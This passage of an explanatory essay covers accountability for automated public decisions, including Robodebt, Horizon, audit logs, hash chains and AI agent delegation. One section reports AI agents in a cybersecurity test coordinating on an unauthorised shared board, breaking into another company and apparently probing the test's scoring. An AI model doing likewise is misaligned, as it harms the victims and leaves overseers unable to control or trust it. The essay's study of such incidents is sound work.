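Before September 2023, responsibility was spread across many people. DEWR's policy staff knew the program cancelled payments automatically and assumed the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers said the new wording was never designed to support automated decisions, but they assumed the policy staff understood what that implied. Services Australia asked the right question and then accepted DEWR's assurance. It could not show Anderson any record of how it had reached that view.

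Later checks missed the error for a similar reason. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but its staff assumed that these cancellations were lawful. Anderson could not establish that DEWR's software tests ever compared the program with the statute. The same 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to issue a framework of protections, such as natural justice and transparency, for job seekers who use digital services. The framework was still a draft in August 2025 because the secretary had deferred it to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

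After September 2023 DEWR could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. It took almost six weeks to request formal advice, and it let the cancellations continue for about four months after receiving the draft in March. Anderson is unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them in September, but he thinks it knew enough by March. In his view, it passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers. That criticism is fair, because a pause would only have delayed some penalties, while each cancellation took a month's income from someone already poor. After the pause, another 45 people wrongly lost payments through automatic decisions under a related provision, which DEWR did not suspend until late September.

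The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations addressed to it in this report and in a second one that December, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The government also announced A$44 million for the framework, largely for human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Weeks earlier, the government had launched an aged care system in which assessors could not act on their own judgement of a person's circumstances.

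### What the signature is worth

When a Services Australia official recorded a failure, she truthfully vouched that she had considered the person's excuse and rejected it. She had not considered whether to cancel the payment. Under a deeming provision, the program's decision to cancel counted as that of DEWR's secretary, who had not considered it either. There were therefore no reasons to give a job seeker who asked why nobody had shown leniency.

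The aged care delegate's signature has a different defect. She has taken every step the law gives her, but she can vouch only for what happened before the algorithm ran, such as whether the assessor asked the questions properly and entered the answers accurately. If the widow asks why she is at level 3 and not level 4, the delegate can only tell her that the tool produced level 3. It would be more honest for the notice to say that the delegate checked the answers and the department's rules set the level.

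That would also fit an argument for the ban on overrides, that it makes responsibility clearer. If the delegate could change the level, the department could answer every complaint by saying that she should have done so, and she would end up in the moral crumple zone. If she can't, the people who wrote the rules plainly set the level. The rules will also treat similar answers alike, so correcting one bad rule could help thousands of people at once.

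The argument is sound but incomplete. Someone has to be able to find and question the people responsible for the rules, and those people have to learn when the rules fail. Aged care did badly on both. An official could not tell the Senate committee when the government was first briefed on using an algorithm, and Henderson rejects what became of the tool she helped design. Anderson found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. For most of the first year, outsiders could not read the rules they were supposed to hold someone responsible for.

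A ban on overrides doesn't eliminate judgement either. An assessor who is sure that the widow needs level 5 may be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool produces it. The file would then falsely state that she can't wash herself, and nobody would know that the assessor had made a decision. If the law let the assessor override the level and give written reasons, the same judgement would appear under the assessor's name, and the department could reject it if the reasons were poor. If assessors in many towns kept raising the level for people with dementia, the department would also have good evidence that the rule was wrong.

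## What must a record contain to lead back to a person?

When an assessor changes a funding level under her own name and writes down why, the record leads back to her. Most records of automated decisions contain less. The tenant's lawyer has a draw report with a date, a claim number and one judge's name, but it doesn't show who marked two other judges absent.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. An entry for the tenant's draw would need roughly these fields:

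| Field | Contents | Person it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 417, first draw, 4 March, 9:14; result: Judge 4 | Anyone who repeated the draw |
| Inputs | The five judges, their open cases and two absences, with the name of whoever entered each absence, the time and the reason | The data supplier |
| Rule version | Version 12 of the program, and the written rule it carries out | The rule-writer |
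| User | The registrar, under her own login | The user |
| Authority | The court president's order of 10 January, which put version 12 into use | The authoriser |
| Override | Who saw the result and could change it, whether anyone did, and why | The corrector |

The inputs need the most detail, because an entry reading "3 judges available" would hide the secretary's two false absences. Each login has to belong to one person, because if the whole registry shares a password, the log can't show which person acted. "No override" should be recorded explicitly, since a blank could mean either that nobody changed the result or that nobody recorded the change.

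A screening system's log must include the cases that the program let through. When the American courts' software missed a judge's Exxon shares, it produced no alert for anyone to find later. If the program uses a learned score, each entry also needs the model's version, the score and the threshold. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk when staff review only those at 0.75 or above. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or someone may have set the threshold too high for that type of payment, and nobody can tell which from a log that contains only the word "passed".

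Solozobov also points out that many logs contain enough information to reproduce a decision but not to assess it. Rerunning the tenant's draw with the same inputs would produce Judge 4 again. To assess the draw, an investigator must know whether those were the right inputs, whether the rule suited the purpose and whether anyone should have intervened.

### Who did it and who allowed it

Even a complete account of what happened may not show who authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that its underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank's technical records may show which version of the chatbot was running and how engineers had configured it. But the approval to offer the chatbot to that type of customer, and any conditions attached,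 may be in somebody's email.

Their proposal puts both kinds of record in one log. Programs write the technical entries automatically, and people write approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and attestations (statements that, for example, the evaluation was complete). Each human entry includes the person who owns the decision, the reason, the versions it covers, any limits, and references to supporting documents. Because both kinds of entry use the same identifiers, an auditor can check whether any version went live before somebody approved it.

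That check would have been useful at many organisations, but it would not have caught the unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia. The law changed while the program stayed the same, so there was no new version to approve. A log of events would have contained only cancellations that followed the program's rule. The important missing record was of who had concluded that the rule still fitted the law, and on what advice. An approval should therefore specify the legal provision it relies on and lapse when that provision changes, so that someone has to approve the program again.

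An approval entry also doesn't prove that the person it names reviewed the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software prompts a person to type the decision owner's name, and a digital signature is optional. Without a signature or a personal login, the entry shows only that someone typed the court president's name. Even if she typed it herself, she may not have read the test report.

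### A log that nobody can quietly edit

If the secretary can edit the log, she can delete her false absences once the lawyer starts asking questions. A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable. It is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program calculates from a text of any length. SHA-256, the method Ojewale and colleagues use, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, changing even a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

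In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint together. A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Let $e_n$ be a number that stands for entry $n$, and let its fingerprint be

$$h_n = \text{the remainder when } 7h_{n-1} + e_n \text{ is divided by } 97$$

with a starting value of $h_0 = 10$. The first entry is 5, for the five judges in the division, so its fingerprint is $7 \times 10 + 5 = 75$. The second is 2, for the two absences. Seven times 75 plus 2 is 527, which leaves a remainder of 42.

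| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges in the division | 5 | 75 | 75 |
| Judges marked absent | 2 | 42 | 40 |
| Judge who gets the claim | 4 | 7 | 90 |
| Registrar who sends the file | 6 | 55 | 54 |

If the secretary changes the 2 to a 0, the stored fingerprint of 42 no longer matches the entry. She can replace it with 40, but then the third fingerprint is wrong, and if she corrects that, the fourth is wrong.

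She could also recalculate everything from the second entry onwards, which would take a computer a moment. The chain therefore protects against her only if somebody outside the court has a copy of a later fingerprint. If the court had emailed the final 55 to the local bar association that evening, her rewritten log would end in 54 and the two would not match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. An outside copy is also needed to show that entries are missing from the end of the log. If she deletes the last two entries, the first two still fit together, so Ojewale and colleagues aren't quite right that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has cut entries off.

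The toy formula would be useless in practice because a forger could change the 2 to 99 and still get the same fingerprint, 42. SHA-256 is designed to make that kind of substitution infeasible.

### A draw that outsiders can repeat

A court can also use a hash to let outsiders check the draw itself:

1. At noon, the court closes the day's list of claims and records which judges are available for them: Judges 1, 4 and 5. It publishes a fingerprint of the list, which commits it to those names without yet revealing them.
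2. That evening, the national lottery draws its numbers. Under a rule that the court announced long before, they form the seed, the number from which the program calculates the result. Suppose the seed is 271,828.
3. The program adds the claim number, 417, to get 272,245. It divides this by the number of judges on the list, three, and the remainder is 1. A remainder of 0 means the first judge on the list, 1 the second and 2 the third, so Judge 4 gets the claim.
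4. The court reveals the list. The tenant's lawyer calculates its fingerprint, compares it with the one published at noon, and repeats the sum.

The engineer who reviewed Poland's SLPS wanted it to use public random numbers because, with only one list and one lottery result for each day, nobody at the court could repeat the draw until a favoured judge came up, or alter the list after seeing the seed.

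A real court would need two refinements. First, it would add a long random number to the list before hashing it and reveal that number afterwards. Otherwise, because five judges can form only 31 lists, an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find out who was away. Second, it would hash the seed and the claim number together instead of adding them. With addition, a litigant who filed three claims in a row would get each of the three judges once, and could then drop the two claims that went to judges she disliked.

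If all five judges had been on the list, the remainder would have been 0 and the claim would have gone to Judge 1, so the two false absences changed the outcome. Yet the lawyer would find that the fingerprint matches, the sum is correct and the log is intact. Hash chains and verifiable draws can show that nobody changed the inputs after a certain time, but they can't show that the inputs were true or that the log includes everything that happened. They do make a lie easier to contradict, because once the court reveals the list, Judge 2 can see that she wasn't on it and may remember that she was in her office that morning.

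### The branch accounts in Horizon

In the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted hundreds of people based on computer records that few outsiders could check. Subpostmasters run local post office branches, mostly as self-employed contractors. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting program from Fujitsu that used fixed rules rather than machine learning. If Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £20,000 and its safe held £15,000, the Post Office could demand the missing £5,000 from the subpostmaster and prosecute her for theft or false accounting. The shortfalls Horizon reported in effect selected people for investigation, although it wasn't designed as a screening system.

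The subpostmaster might have taken the £5,000, or someone might have miscounted the cash. A software fault could also have produced the wrong total, or an engineer could have altered the accounts from another building. Only a record that distinguished these causes could show whether there had been a crime.

The Post Office long denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that Fujitsu's engineers could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, the branch accounting system, which ran until 2010, a transaction inserted by an engineer could look as though the subpostmaster had entered it at her own counter. Until 2015, Fujitsu's log of its most privileged users recorded only when they logged on and off. An investigator who compared this log with the branch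 records could therefore establish that an engineer had been logged on at the time of a suspicious transaction, but not that he had made it.

Fujitsu also held more detailed audit data, which the Post Office had to request. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* and found serious failures to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose known problems to defendants. In many of the cases, the Post Office had not obtained the audit data or had not examined it for faults, and a more detailed log would not have helped where nobody requested it.

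Counts of the convictions vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, which probably covers only the prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. The public inquiry puts the total across the UK at about 1,000. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, so the annual number rose roughly sevenfold. Such an increase soon after a new accounting program arrived should have made someone at the Post Office suspicious of the program. The Post Office could have used the audit data to test another possible explanation, that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden.

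In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk, without individual appeals. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### What the inquiry and the police have found

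The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the harm to victims. Williams considered it a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

Williams also gave an early indication of who he thought knew about the faults. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) quotes him as satisfied that a number of "senior, and not-so-senior" employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some staff also knew of faults in the later version. Williams has not yet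 published his conclusions about who was to blame. In July 2026 he said his final report was some months away, and *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, a UA.News article relaying a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The criminal investigation, Operation Olympos, has so far led to no charges. At the end of November 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest. They had interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution and were preparing files for prosecutors, Rowe reports. They had 135 investigators and hoped to have 200 by April. In May 2026 they aimed to submit the files by early 2028 and warned that without more staff this could take up to five years longer, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They will give a new timetable after the inquiry's final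 report.

A prosecutor must prove what a particular person knew on a particular date. By May the police had collected eight million documents. But if an organisation never recorded who was told about a fault, and who then decided to continue the prosecutions, the police have to piece that together from old emails and interviews with people who may not want to remember.

### The presumption that computers work

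Subpostmasters found it harder to defend themselves because courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission recommended the presumption, as Computer Weekly explains. The Post Office was still installing Horizon when the repeal took effect.

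The presumption that a computer was working correctly spares the prosecution from calling a witness to vouch for every till and breathalyser when nobody seriously doubts the machine. If a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side must prove that it was, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. But a subpostmaster who wanted to show a fault in Horizon needed the error reports and audit data held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was often also the prosecutor.

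The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The consultation closed that April, and the presumption apparently still applies. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argued in its submission that software developers and the prosecution should have to prove that a system is reliable.

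The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including with AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. That line would be difficult to draw. Horizon, for example, recorded individual sales and then calculated a shortfall from them. If the reform covered only the shortfall, the prosecution might still be able to rely on the presumption for the list of sales, even though an engineer could have inserted one of the sales.

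The ministry could keep most of the convenience of the presumption by requiring the prosecution, before relying on it, to disclose the software's known faults and a log of everyone who could alter the data. The prosecution could do this easily for a breathalyser with good maintenance records. In the Horizon cases, disclosure would have exposed the engineers' access and the gaps in their log.

### Six months of logs

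Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law requires something different.

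For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields the log must contain. Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. By contrast, a recruitment system's log could satisfy Article 12 without naming the recruiter who approved a rejection, although the employer might have to record the name for other reasons.

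Six months is also a short minimum. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need longer to find others with the same experience, and some subpostmasters waited more than twenty years for a court to hear about Horizon's faults. But keeping everything indefinitely raises privacy problems, because these logs contain personal information about applicants and a minute-by-minute account of what employees did. A deployer could reasonably delete most of the raw data early but keep the output, the rule version and the names of the people involved for as long as anyone can bring a claim.

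These duties, like the Act's duties on human oversight, will not apply to recruitment and benefits systems until December 2027. They don't cover fixed-rule programs such as a court's random draw or Horizon.

### An audit trail shared between companies

Ojewale and colleagues go well beyond the Act's minimum. They want a language model's audit trail to run from the choice of the model and its training data through adaptation, testing, release and everyday use, and to include complaints, incidents and repairs. For each incident, it would record who assessed the problem, what evidence they consulted and what they decided.

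They use an imaginary hospital group to explain why the trail must cross company boundaries. A supplier trains a model to draft notes of doctors' appointments, and the hospitals connect it to their patient records. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The supplier may have trained the model on poor examples, the hospitals may have configured it badly, or the doctors may have approved drafts without reading them. The evidence for each cause would be in a different place, and the supplier may refuse to hand over its training records.

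Under the proposal, the supplier could instead publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a hash of the relevant file and a short summary. An auditor could then confirm which version of the model the hospital received. If the supplier later showed her the full file, she could check that it hadn't changed. This would prevent a supplier from changing its records after an accident, but it wouldn't require the supplier to show anyone the file. The hospital would have to secure that access in its contract before anything went wrong.

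The demonstration software shows that this kind of logging can take very little extra code, but not that busy staff will give honest reasons for their approvals. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. If follow-ups slowed down a week after someone changed a template, investigators can use the log to find whom to ask about the change, but they still have to find out whether it caused the delays.

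### When agents delegate to other agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions and may pass parts of the work to other agents. Solozobov compares how well different kinds of system could fill in a six-part record of each decision. He concludes that a rule-based program could routinely fill in five parts, while a group of agents could not reliably fill in any, because the decision, the evidence and the responsibility are spread among them. He bases this on how such systems are built and did not test real ones. He may be too optimistic about rule-based programs, whose authorship he considers easy to trace. The Australian cancellations came from a program with fixed rules, and several teams still assumed that someone else had checked it.

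An operations manager at a courier company might tell a planning agent to find a replacement van. The planning agent asks a booking agent to hire one, and the booking agent makes a deal with a rental firm's agent. If the van is the wrong size, the rental firm's log may show only that an account called "booking-7" placed the order. That entry leads to a person only if the courier company recorded who was responsible for the account that day. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cite an estimate that accounts and keys belonging to software outnumber those of people by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. They warn that every handover between agents is a potential gap in accountability, and that organisations rarely verify these handovers or assign responsibility for them.

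Signed credentials could record each handover. The manager digitally signs a file with a key she keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the secret key signed exactly that file. Her credential might authorise the planning agent to spend up to £500 on vans until Friday. The planning agent would sign a second credential that lets the booking agent spend up to £200 until Wednesday. The rental firm could then check both signatures and confirm that the £200 falls within the £500 and that the authority began with the manager. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a similar model, ARIA, which records every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify.

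But agents with valid credentials can still do something together that nobody approved. If the planning agent gives five booking agents £200 each, every credential is within the manager's limit, but together the agents can spend £1,000. The company would also need to keep a running total and refuse the third booking if the first two had used £400. Kurtz and Krawiecka make the same point more generally, that a series of individually permitted steps can lead to a result no one considered when giving permission.

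A signature also identifies a key, not the person using it. If an assistant signs with the manager's secret key, the credentials will lead to the wrong person. If the manager did sign, she has to explain why she let an agent spend £500, but she may have had no reason to expect it to order the wrong van. The credentials can show where the permission came from, but the company still has to decide who should have checked the order.

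### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators can learn a great deal from records of agents' messages, even when the agents were not supposed to communicate. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

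To produce those figures, investigators needed messages that they could link to individual agents and put in order. A log of only each agent's final result would not have been enough. The messages let them distinguish the agents that took part from those that didn't, and study what the agents appeared to be trying to do. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. Because this is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, it is less certain than the number of messages.

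An outside investigator also depends on the company to preserve its records and hand them over, as the subpostmasters depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu. 70,000 messages between agents would not by themselves identify the employee who approved the test or whoever was supposed to monitor it. Investigators would need OpenAI's record of who authorised the test, what safeguards that person required and who received the first warning.

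## When automated schemes failed, which officials were held responsible?

Few officials were penalized over Robodebt, Australia's failed automated program for recovering welfare overpayments, even though two inquiries had unusually good records and named individuals. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents to the Royal Commission and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A later inquiry questioned the central officials again and could often establish to the minute when someone had sent a draft.

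### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, it searched for people who had under-reported their wages while claiming benefits. The law required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight, but the program took each person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight.

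Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. The program spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit.

Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by A$400, so over 13 fortnights the program calculates a debt of A$5,200, though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the fortnights when she worked, but she wasn't claiming the benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

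She could challenge the program's calculation. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the government demanded the money. Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to have such steady pay.

Staff had used income averaging before Robodebt, but only as a last resort after looking for better evidence. They could manage fewer than 30,000 investigations a year by hand. The new scheme planned about 867,000 over three years, which was possible only if averaging became the default for anyone who did not respond. Some officials argued that this was the same practice on a larger scale, which helped keep the scheme running for four years.

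### From the proposal to the Solicitor-General

Two departments with similar names shared responsibility. Human Services, now Services Australia, paid benefits and ran the program. Social Services set the policy and was responsible for the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives most of the following chain:

| Date | Who held the decision | What they did |
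|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Human Services officers | Began developing a plan to match reported income with averaged tax data |
| 2014 | Social Services lawyers | Advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Authorised further work, on a brief that said the law would have to change |
| March 2015 | The cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee | Approved a version that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
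| 2015–2016 | Human Services | Ran a pilot by hand, then automated the process |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Reported that the scheme met legal requirements, after which it resumed following a pause |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government | Stopped raising debts from averaged income alone |

The legal warning disappeared between February and March 2015. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that the way of calculating income could not change without new legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would involve no averaging. The cabinet submission then included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments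 calculated", although averaging was still the core of the plan.

Other warnings followed the launch. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided a case against the government. An internal Human Services case summary recorded no grounds for appeal. That July the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a lawyers' conference. Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme's problems, and paid for a final report that PwC nearly finished but never delivered.

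The Ombudsman's staff had found the flaw. A draft appendix to the April 2017 report concluded that no statute authorised this kind of averaging, but somebody removed it before publication. The National Anti-Corruption Commission calls the removal unexplained. The lack of an explanation is serious because the published report reassured officials who might otherwise have asked for new legal advice.

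### Settlements without a trial

Deanna Amato sued over her debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged tax data could not prove she owed anything. A class action followed, and in June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in which the government paid A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

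Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He added that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The claimants' lawyers later returned to court with evidence from the Royal Commission. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew they were exceeding their powers or was reckless about it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Because both class actions ended in settlements, no trial judge ruled on what individual officials had known.

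### The Royal Commission and its sealed chapter

The government elected in May 2022 set up a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge. In July 2023 she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and criticised four former ministers by name. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* summarises her findings. Morrison had "allowed cabinet to be misled". Christian Porter could probably have ended the scheme in 2017 by asking for advice on its legal basis. Alan Tudge knew by January 2017 that people were getting inaccurate debt notices, but would not consider changing its fundamentals. Stuart Robert quoted statistics in public that he knew could not be right.

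Morrison called the findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated. Porter said he had acted in good faith on the advice he received, Tudge denied abusing his power, and Robert pointed out that he was the minister who had obtained the legal advice and closed the scheme.

A Royal Commission can compel evidence and publish conclusions, but it can't punish anyone. Holmes therefore referred allegations to the federal police, the Public Service Commission, the heads of departments, a legal body and the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. She put the referrals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice those bodies' work. The public did not see the chapter until March 2026, when the Attorney-General said all the resulting investigations were over.

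### Breaches of the code of conduct

The Public Service Commission, which enforces the code of conduct for federal officials, could act on carelessness and poor leadership as well as dishonesty. In September 2024 it announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times. It named only two, both former heads of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell, who led the department when the scheme began, had committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice and allowing a culture in which staff did not scrutinise problems. Renée Leon, who succeeded her in September 2017, had committed 13, mostly for being slow to get legal advice and for what her department told the Ombudsman.

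The number of breaches is a poor measure of an official's blame. Leon asked her chief counsel in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and she led the department when it stopped. The Canberra Times' *Prime Minister calls robodebt scheme a 'gross betrayal and a human tragedy'* reports that she told the Royal Commission Robert had at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme.

Agencies could punish only officials who still worked for them. By June 2024 investigators had found breaches by four serving officials and three former ones, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. Agency heads could impose penalties on the serving officials ranging from a reprimand or fine to demotion. Campbell had resigned in July 2023, soon after the Royal Commission reported, so she faced no penalty beyond the finding itself. Holmes had recommended stronger powers to discipline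 former agency heads.

### A refusal and a conflict of interest

In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission announced that it would not investigate any of the six referrals Holmes had sent it, which concerned Morrison and five officials. Its reasons, quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, were that it did not expect significant new evidence, that repeated investigations could be oppressive and reach inconsistent results, and that, unlike the Public Service Commission, it had no power to impose sanctions.

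These concerns were reasonable, but the last one did not apply to Morrison. The Public Service Commission had referrals on the five officials but no authority over a former minister, so the refusal left nobody examining whether he had acted corruptly.

The decision lasted less than a year. The anti-corruption commission's head, Paul Brereton, had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The commission's independent inspector found that he had mismanaged the conflict through a mistake of law or fact that amounted to "officer misconduct". A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and decided that all six deserved investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour took over the matter in April 2025, with Nettle advising her and Brereton excluded.

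### What the March 2026 report found

Kilgour had to decide whether each person had acted dishonestly, for an improper purpose or in some other corrupt way. Bad administration was not enough. She found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six.

Kilgour found that Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services in February 2015 by saying that the plan would not involve averaging. She did not believe he had forgotten or misunderstood the plan, because Human Services could not have handled 867,000 cases by hand, and the expected savings of A$1.2 billion depended on averaging the income of people who failed to reply. Withnell had also edited a brief in July 2015 which stated that 60% of people in the pilot had not responded and that staff had raised debts from the tax data. But Kilgour was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet, because colleagues might by then have persuaded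 him that the law need not change. She thought he had given in to relentless pressure from Golightly, which may have made him less morally culpable.

Wilson deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. When the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, her department sent a favourable opinion from that January and left out the unfavourable one from 2014. On 1 March, it sent a second reply that included the 2014 advice but implied that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the legal problem. Wilson approved that reply knowing it was misleading. Kilgour thought she feared that an honest account would expose how negligently she had let the scheme proceed. Kilgour did, however, clear her of misleading the Ombudsman at their introductory meeting, which covered only the scope of the investigation.

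Catherine Halbert, another senior Social Services official, helped write the misleading reply of 1 March. Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by her. Halbert had not taken part in the 2015 decisions, had pieced together an explanation from other people's emails, and had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.

Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of Human Services, assured Leon in 2018 that decision-makers could rely on the best available evidence, but no such legal principle existed. Kilgour accepted that Musolino believed it, because the department's specialist lawyers had repeatedly made the same argument. She had also suggested inviting the Ombudsman back for another review, which would have been strange if she knew the scheme was unlawful. Kilgour did not find her dishonest or corrupt.

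Kilgour cleared Campbell of all three allegations: that she had knowingly helped to mislead the cabinet, stopped a request for legal advice, and told PwC not to deliver its report. Kilgour thought Golightly had probably given PwC that instruction because she feared a leak. Some of the evidence for this was circumstantial, such as Golightly's responsibility for the contract and her fear of criticism. Golightly had died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not respond to this conclusion.

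Morrison was the hardest case, because Holmes and Kilgour applied different standards to him. The February brief had told him that the law would need to change, but the March submission said it would not. Holmes thought Morrison should have asked why. The government's Cabinet Handbook makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Kilgour found no corrupt conduct. She accepted that he had relied on his department and on the checks in the cabinet process. The plan was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's submission, and she thought he was unlikely to have noticed the contradiction.

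Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as clearing him of misleading the cabinet. It does clear him of dishonesty, but Kilgour also wrote that a minister is "ultimately responsible" for a defective submission even without any personal failing. In Bovens's terms, Morrison still had something to explain to Parliament and the voters.

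Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. She could make her findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use the answers they had given in her investigation. Wilson, for instance, had previously said that she could not remember, but then told Kilgour that she had probably left out the 2014 advice herself. The anti-corruption commission had wrongly expected no significant new evidence, but the evidence it obtained could not support a prosecution.

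### A cabinet resigns in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. It used a machine-learning model to select some applications for checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But the most damaging rule was a human one, under which officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over small errors such as a missing signature. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019.

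Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, after a parliamentary committee condemned the affair. The resignation was a clear act of political accountability, but its effects were limited because an election was already due in March, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next cabinet.

The finance ministry had itself asked prosecutors to consider two possible crimes, discrimination and an official knowingly demanding money that nobody owes. Earlier that January, the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. They saw no sign that individual officials had acted with the knowledge or intent these crimes require. Dutch law also protects the state, including the tax authority, from prosecution for carrying out its core public tasks. The prosecutors thought politicians should answer for the policy choices. The data protection authority fined the tax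 authority, including €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

### Michigan's officials in court

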